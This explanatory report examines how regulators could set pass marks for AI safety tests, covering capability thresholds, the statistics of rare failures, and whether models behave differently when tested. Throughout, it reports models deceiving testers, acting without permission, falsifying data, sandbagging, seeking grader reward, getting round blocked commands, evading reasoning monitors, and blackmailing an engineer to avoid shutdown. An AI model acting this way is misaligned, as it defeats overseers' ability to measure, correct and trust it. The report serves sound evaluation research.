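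*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue without the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

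So a developer's own tests can stop a release, even one planned for the following month. The tests may not have been the only reason for the delay. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies faced new pressure over the misuse of their models.

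OpenAI disclosed very little about the pass mark. In the quoted statement, Jain names the two areas in which the model fell short but gives no test, score or threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, attributes the decision to needing more time to meet the company's safety standards, and says the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

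Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the next model met the same standard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's report that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most behaviour tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard. English builders could also loosen a design target after a disappointing airtightness test, but the legal limit was public and stayed the same.

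### Where the published pass marks come from

OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, based on written descriptions of those abilities. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model has "High" biological ability if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It has "Critical" ability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI can't test for these abilities by asking volunteers to make a weapon, so it uses substitute tests and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level described.

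The thresholds for High come from experts' scores on the same questions. One test has 322 problems about virology experiments that have gone wrong. When 36 virologists tried such problems, they averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that score to 31% and used it as the 80th-percentile score. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

The model scored 41% on another test, about errors in published laboratory procedures, well below the experts' 54%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the model exceeded three of the four thresholds, and the company treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI also thinks two of those three tests may no longer be informative because models now score so well on them.

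Expert performance is a sensible reference point that anyone can understand, but the risk doesn't change sharply at the 80th percentile. A novice might become dangerous with help from an adviser well below that level, or might fail in the laboratory even with help from one above it.

The thresholds for Critical are less well supported. In one test, the model predicts how readily certain bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry a protein from various mammals. OpenAI set the threshold at a combined score of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42, and a version without refusals scored 0.45. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set and expects to revise them.

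When a model scores above the threshold, OpenAI's leaders decide what to do, on the advice of an internal safety group and using what the company's policy calls "holistic judgment". They may still release a model that has a dangerous ability. The 2025 policy was to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. When GPT-6 Astra reached that level for computer attacks, OpenAI delayed parts of its development, strengthened the safeguards and then released it. The ability test therefore leads to a judgement about safeguards, for which OpenAI has published no figure comparable to its ability thresholds.

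Other developers have similar policies. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels" and starts adding protections before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scored highest, at 34%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

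Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct. Their criteria build on an earlier proposal by a team that included three of them, so the low marks partly reflect a demanding standard. A more serious problem for anyone who wants a pass mark is that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies' thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

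OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Neither definition gives a maximum acceptable probability, and without one nobody can derive a passing test score from the harm.

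The *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

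### From a score to an estimate of harm

Dividing an airtightness result by 20 gives an estimate of everyday draughts, and researchers can check this single modelled step by measuring the air flow in ordinary houses. Turning a biology score into an estimate of harm takes many more steps, most of them very hard to check.

The example below begins with GPT-6 Astra's actual result on the virology test. All the figures from the third step onwards are invented.

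| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model answers virology questions | 55.78% correct | Measured |
| 2. Testers count its refusals as correct answers | 63.11% | Modelled |
| 3. Its advice raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | An increase of 0.0009 | Modelled |
| 4. Some people try this each year | 10 people | Modelled |
| 5. Some of them get past the safeguards | 1 in 10 | Partly measured, because tests count attacks rather than people |
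| 6. A successful attack kills people | 10,000 deaths | Modelled |

Multiplying the figures from the last four steps gives 0.0009 × 10 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 9 extra deaths a year on average. Almost every year would have no extra deaths, but each year there would be about a 1 in 1,100 chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people.

Suppose instead that the model's advice raises a novice's chance of success to 1 in 100, and that 100 people try each year. The estimate becomes 990 deaths a year, 110 times higher, with exactly the same test score. The score is not one of the numbers multiplied, and it affects the estimate only through the third step, where someone gives an opinion on what a model with that score could do for a novice. Adding more questions to the test would make the first line more precise but leave the rest as uncertain as before.

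Laboratory uplift studies can replace some of the guesswork with measurement. Volunteers attempt harmless procedures with or without a model's help, and researchers compare how many succeed. OpenAI has used such studies and accepts that further ones could change its view of GPT-6 Astra. The results are direct evidence about the third step, although someone still has to argue that harmless procedures are a fair substitute for dangerous ones. The studies cannot measure how many people would try to make a weapon.

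A measured test of an AI system needs a model of how its results relate to the harm the regulator wants to prevent. Anyone who sets a pass mark assumes such a relationship, even if they don't write it down. Some behaviour tests need fewer assumptions. A test for unauthorized payments in a simulated office measures the behaviour the customer fears, so the main assumption is that the system would act the same way in a real office. A fixed pass mark would be easier to justify for such a test than for one of biological knowledge, yet OpenAI has published its thresholds for biology and not for behaviour.

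## How much testing would show that a dangerous failure is rare enough?

If a regulator set a pass mark for behaviour such as unauthorized payments by an AI system doing office work, the mark would have to be a maximum failure rate, because no system is perfect and a short run without failures may be luck. The number of trials needed to show that a system meets the mark rises quickly as the permitted rate falls.

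### The rule of three

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would have made the run only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

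AISI ran GPT-6 Astra about 500 times under each set of instructions. If the model had never gone after an outside target in those runs, the upper bound on the rate would have been 3/500, or 0.6%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests would still fail about 1,000 times. Showing that it would fail at most once on average would take three billion trials without a failure.

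Real tests are much smaller than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put a typical evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day.

More common failures are easier to measure. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 cases of serious overreach by GPT-6 Astra. That is about one task in 1,600, with a 95% range from roughly one in 1,100 to one in 2,300. A regulator could reasonably set a pass mark for failures that common.

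A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 4.7 million trials instead of three million. If an automated monitor overlooks one failure in five, the developer needs 3.75 million trials with nothing flagged, instead of three million. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in three million trials, and somebody has to check them all.

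### The limits engineers found in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

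Some software engineers hoped to save time by repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from real programs. For one program, they extrapolated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The easy faults show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find.

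Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that get few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot that answers short questions has some of the same advantage, because its developer can run many copies at once. An AI agent that works on a project for a day is much more expensive to test a million times.

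Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a tester who starts with no view about how often a program fails and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that the program survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. A failure-free run therefore supports predictions about a period of roughly the same length, and very little beyond it.

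### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic, the rule of three, to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

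That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

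Ten years later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, has come close to the smallest of those distances. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the record includes at least one death. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's cars in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so this one has to be included too. With one death, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

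For less extreme outcomes, the evidence is already strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about 3 instead of 58. The company chose that comparison, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that insurers' researchers found a similar advantage in a smaller set of miles, with 81% fewer injury crashes. Clubic adds that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. In June, Waymo (2026) said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take over 40 years.

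Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so it exposed the public to the risk while measuring it. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot schemes, with rules that change as evidence comes in. Gradual release suits a product whose failures are survivable, but it would be unsuitable for measuring how often a model helps someone start an epidemic.

### Passing and failing by luck

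Luck also affects tests of more ordinary abilities. On an exam with 300 questions and a pass mark of 95%, a system passes if it gets no more than 15 wrong. A system whose true success rate is 93% will get 21 wrong on average, but the number varies from one set of questions to another. Adding up the binomial probabilities of 0 to 15 wrong answers gives a 10.3% chance that this system will pass when it should fail. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision for other systems and for a longer exam.

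| True success rate | Wrong decision | 300 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | False pass | 10.3% | Below 0.001% |
| 94% | False pass | 27.9% | About 1% |
| 96% | False fail | 15.1% | About 0.3% |
| 97% | False fail | 2.0% | Below 0.001% |

With only 300 questions, the regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it allows 13 wrong answers instead of 15, the 93% system's chance of passing falls to 3.8%, but the 96% system's chance of failing rises from 15.1% to 31.6%. A longer exam reduces both errors, but no exam can reliably separate systems that are almost exactly at the pass mark.

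Retakes are a more serious problem. If a developer is allowed five attempts at the 300-question exam, with new questions each time, the 93% system has a 42% chance of passing at least once. A disclosure rule like the one MHCLG plans for construction products would expose the failed attempts, and so would requiring developers to register each attempt in advance.

### Why a million trials may not count as a million

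These calculations all assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of real use. Tests of AI systems violate that assumption in several ways, nearly all of which make a record without failures look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

Some users search for failures. A fault that affects one ordinary request in a million can affect every request from someone who knows the wording that triggers it, and that person may publish the wording. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that deliberate attacks can make catastrophic failures much more common than they were in testing.

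Trials may also not be independent. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each and sees no failures. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the three million results amount to only 3,000 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. But running each prompt only once can miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. A good test therefore needs many different prompts and many attempts at each.

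Copies of a model share their weaknesses because they share their weights, so a prompt that makes one copy fail is likely to make them all fail on the same day. Compared with independent failures, the average number may stay the same while the worst day becomes much worse. Adding a second model as a monitor helps less if it has the same weaknesses, just as one flood can disable both of a power station's backup generators. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

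Strictly, the count of trials should restart from zero with each new version, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. Restarting the count is probably too harsh for a one-line change to a conventional program, where engineers can often see which parts the change affects. It is more reasonable for a model that has had further training, which can change any of its weights. If the count restarts, a developer that updates its model every month has one month to collect the three million trials for each version.

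### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

One reply is that testers lose information when they record only whether an answer was harmful. A model's answers are partly random, so a query that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one if repeated. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Two models that both gave 1,000 safe answers can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the model with the higher ones is more likely to fail later.

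Their method looks at how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. An invented example shows the idea:

| Queries sampled | Chance of harm from the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 (forecast) |

The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 16, 8, 4 and 2, halving with each tenfold increase in queries, so a tester who has measured the first two can extrapolate to the others. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that the transformed scores should lie on such a line.

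They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, that share fell to 72%, and the forecasts were too low, which is the worse mistake for safety, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries was too low in 72% of cases.

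This is impressive for a method that predicts failures before anyone has seen one, but it does not give a regulator a dependable pass mark. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten could predict 1,000 failures when there would be 10,000. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer is slow. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would have to cover a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far. They may be right, but checking would take the billion queries the method is meant to avoid. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, and did not study attackers who adapt.

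Researchers have since worked on better ways to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to estimate each query's chance of harm with less computation, and uses extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare steps, much as a one-in-a-billion chance equals nine successive chances of one in ten. So far it estimates the chance that a model ranks one chosen token (a word or part of a word) above all others, which is much simpler than a dangerous plan. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) presents a method that picks the prompts most likely to hide a failure and runs them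 again. This should help developers find faults to fix, but it doesn't measure how common failures are in ordinary use, because the prompts are chosen for being likely to fail.

### Adding an argument to the tests

The other reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Engineers know how they built the system and how similar ones have performed. Bayes' rule combines that knowledge with test results. It multiplies the pre-test odds that the system is safe by how many times more likely the results are if it is safe than if it isn't.

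Suppose reviewers think that a system is either sound, failing once in ten million trials, or flawed, failing once in 100,000. They want to be 95% sure that it is sound (odds of 19 to 1). A sound system is slightly more likely than a flawed one to pass each trial, so n trials without a failure multiply the odds that the system is sound by about e^(0.0000099n). The number of trials the reviewers need depends on how confident they were before testing.

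| Confidence before testing | Clean trials needed | Chance that a flawed system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 297,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 75,000 | 47% |
| 99% | None | 100% |

If the reviewers have good reason to be 90% confident that the system is not flawed, they can run 75,000 trials instead of three million. If they are wrong, the flawed system has almost a 50% chance of passing this shorter test. If they start out 99% confident, they already exceed the required confidence and don't need the test to reach it.

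The reviewers could also be wrong about how often a flawed system fails. They can accept fewer trials partly because they assume that no system fails at a rate between one in ten million and one in 100,000. If this system fails twice in a million trials, double the rate the regulator will accept, it would get through 75,000 trials without a failure 86% of the time, but through three million only 0.25% of the time.

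Littlewood and Strigini give a similar warning. They imagine someone who wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only 1,000. That person would already have to think the chance was 46% before the test began. The test raises the estimate by four percentage points, and the rest comes from the prior argument. That argument is modelled evidence, and supplying it is a large part of making a safety case.

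A developer might base its prior on past success. If nothing else is known about its methods and they have worked n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight safe models in a row would give 9/10, which is far too low when the next failure could be a catastrophe. The formula also assumes that the next model is like the last eight, but developers release new models because they can do more.

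Reliability researchers have developed a more cautious version of the method. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes cases in which, after a single failure, no amount of failure-free running is enough. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the prior evidence is weak and the trials may be related, more failure-free runs can reduce the confidence that an assessor is entitled to. This can happen because a very long failure-free run is also what one would see if the trials were near-copies of each other.

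According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the case for it. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of that size. Any further protection the plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could work to a similar limit, claiming only what it can test for the model and relying on other barriers for the rest. It would then have to show that an attack that defeats the model does not also defeat those barriers.

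## Does an AI system behave under test as it does in use?

Three million trials without a failure are weak evidence of safety if the system behaves differently once customers use it. The rule of three assumes that test conditions closely match conditions of use. With AI systems, that assumption can fail if the model detects that it is being tested, if its developer trained it on similar cases, if the test questions are faulty or were already in its training data, or if someone changes the system after the test.

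### Models that recognise a test

Language models can learn to recognize when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected an emissions test.

One way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. A team from the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and questioned models about them. The Decoder reported that the leading models were surprisingly good at telling which were tests. But a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works. Testers therefore also search its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for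 remarks about being tested.

Apollo did this with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Such remarks appeared in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. For the older GPT-5.5, the rate at the high setting was 27.7%. OpenAI found lower rates when it simulated its staff's coding tasks, with 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work, which came from a mix of models, the rate was 0.76%. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) both noted.

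These percentages leave out cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. The written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In a post on how models reason about being graded, OpenAI described reasoning so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want, for instance by concluding that they will reward it for obeying dangerous instructions.

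The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model challenged its testers or refused to continue about 13% of the time, and it generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". When they weakened those patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness could explain only part of its improvement. The patterns were broader than the idea of a test, so weakening them may have changed something else that prevented misbehaviour.

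Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulated security challenges, but the simulations contained inaccuracies that the model sometimes noticed. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the internet. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies overstepped after wrongly concluding that parts of a real environment were simulated. AISI was still running experiments on how much Astra's belief that it was in a simulation affected its actions.

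A model might also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes growing evidence that this already happens.

Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, didn't regard GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

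The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, also found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The report concluded that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct", as quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

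### Realistic settings and a look inside the model

If models can spot artificial tests, testers can try to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's simulation kept each real conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn, while another model imitated the computer tools' responses. To check realism, OpenAI showed a judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) the original and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. The judge would pick a perfect imitation half the time, and it picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated versions 42.6% of the time.

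That is a good imitation, although the judge was an older model that may have missed clues the newer one could see. OpenAI also excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. In the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the cases where Astra wrote that it was being tested, but OpenAI couldn't exclude cases where Astra noticed the test and didn't write about it.

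Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to examine models' internal workings, because models' awareness of being tested increasingly undermines tests of behavior alone. Apollo has an interest in this, since it would use that access itself, but the Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports its argument because it required access to the model's internals. The method is still far from providing a pass mark. Anthropic could show that awareness influenced some results, but it couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

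Reading a model's chain of thought is easier than examining its internal activity, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning and could do more without writing any reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a regulator relied on written reasoning to detect when a model is aware of being tested, the measured rate of awareness could fall even as the actual rate rose.

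### Training on cases like the test

English builders learned to seal gaps during the airtightness test, while the fan was running. AI developers can do something similar by training a model on situations that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such training in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI did not misbehave. They then ran three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour.

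| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI resists and discusses its ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test brought the score down to 1%, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Other training used advice examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to explain what the person should do and why. It reached the same test score with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude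 rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on artificial dilemmas of this kind. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A regulator that used only the blackmail test could not have told these models apart. Kutasov and colleagues audited older models with an older version of Anthropic's own assessment, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Their warning still applies, because training on the test removes the symptom that would have alerted the developer.

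In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles, and then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values. Good behaviour on cases like those in the shared training would therefore be poor evidence of how either model would act elsewhere.

### Models that learn to please their grader

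A developer can produce a similar effect without training on the test. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it may learn to do whatever seems to earn a high score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists ways current systems already pursue high scores, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program and playing down problems.

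A model that aims for good grades is hard to tell apart from one that aims for good work, because they behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain style of code while users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. They then asked both copies for code and compared how often each used the first style.

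Suppose the first copy uses that style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap of 40 percentage points means the model tends to side with the grader. The gap would be about zero if the model ignored both the grader and the users, and negative if it sided with the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other parties stayed small. A test of honesty showed the same pattern. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, much more than it did for the early version.

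The researchers checked their method on a model that another team had trained to cheat for rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 run was an experiment without safety training, so the results don't establish how strongly any released model seeks rewards. But they identify a way for a model to pass an honesty test, by working out that the test rewards honesty.

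One remedy is to use tests that played no part in training. OpenAI built two such tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra. In the first, a safety program had just blocked a command, and the model was supposed to stop or find a safer alternative. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the second, the model ran into barriers such as an "access denied" message while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Astra's training evidently carried over to situations it had not seen, but much less completely in the second test.

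New tests can expose training that is too narrow, as Kutasov and colleagues' audits did. They offer less protection against a model that tries to please its grader, because such a model may recognise a new test as readily as an old one. Højmark and colleagues suggest examining versions of a model during training, before it looks well behaved. A regulator that tests only the finished model would miss the evidence from these earlier versions.

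### Faulty questions and familiar answers

A test can also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, was for a time the industry's standard test of programming ability. The model receives a description of each fault and changes the code to fix it, and automatic checks test whether the repair works. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and three engineers reviewed each one.

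In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, for example by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

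That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that had not already seen the solutions would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The highest score had reached 80.9%. But the problems and their solutions are public, and all three models that OpenAI examined, each from a different company, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 90%, a model that had not seen the solutions would probably have failed, while one that had memorized them might have passed.

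The same faults have the opposite effect in tests of dangerous abilities, where a model passes by scoring low. Remembered answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, and wrong answer keys make it look safer. Wrong keys are not rare, even in prestigious tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

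Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. In an example from CodeSOTA, scaffolding raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 69% to 81%. *SWE-bench Verified*, from Epoch AI, now labels the test "Flawed" and notes that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its set-up in February 2026, which makes earlier and later scores harder to compare.

Developers can exploit this freedom. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of the model's published scores. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and complained that OpenAI had not given the number of questions in one test of factual errors. Later that month OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. Unless a developer publishes every run and its settings,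 outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a real mistake or chose the run with the better score.

### Right once and right every time

Even a sound test can miss failures if each model gets only one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

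Arithmetic accounts for much of the fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. Someone who uses a model for a job with 20 steps will care more about the 54% than the 97%, so a regulator should decide whether its pass mark refers to single answers or whole jobs.

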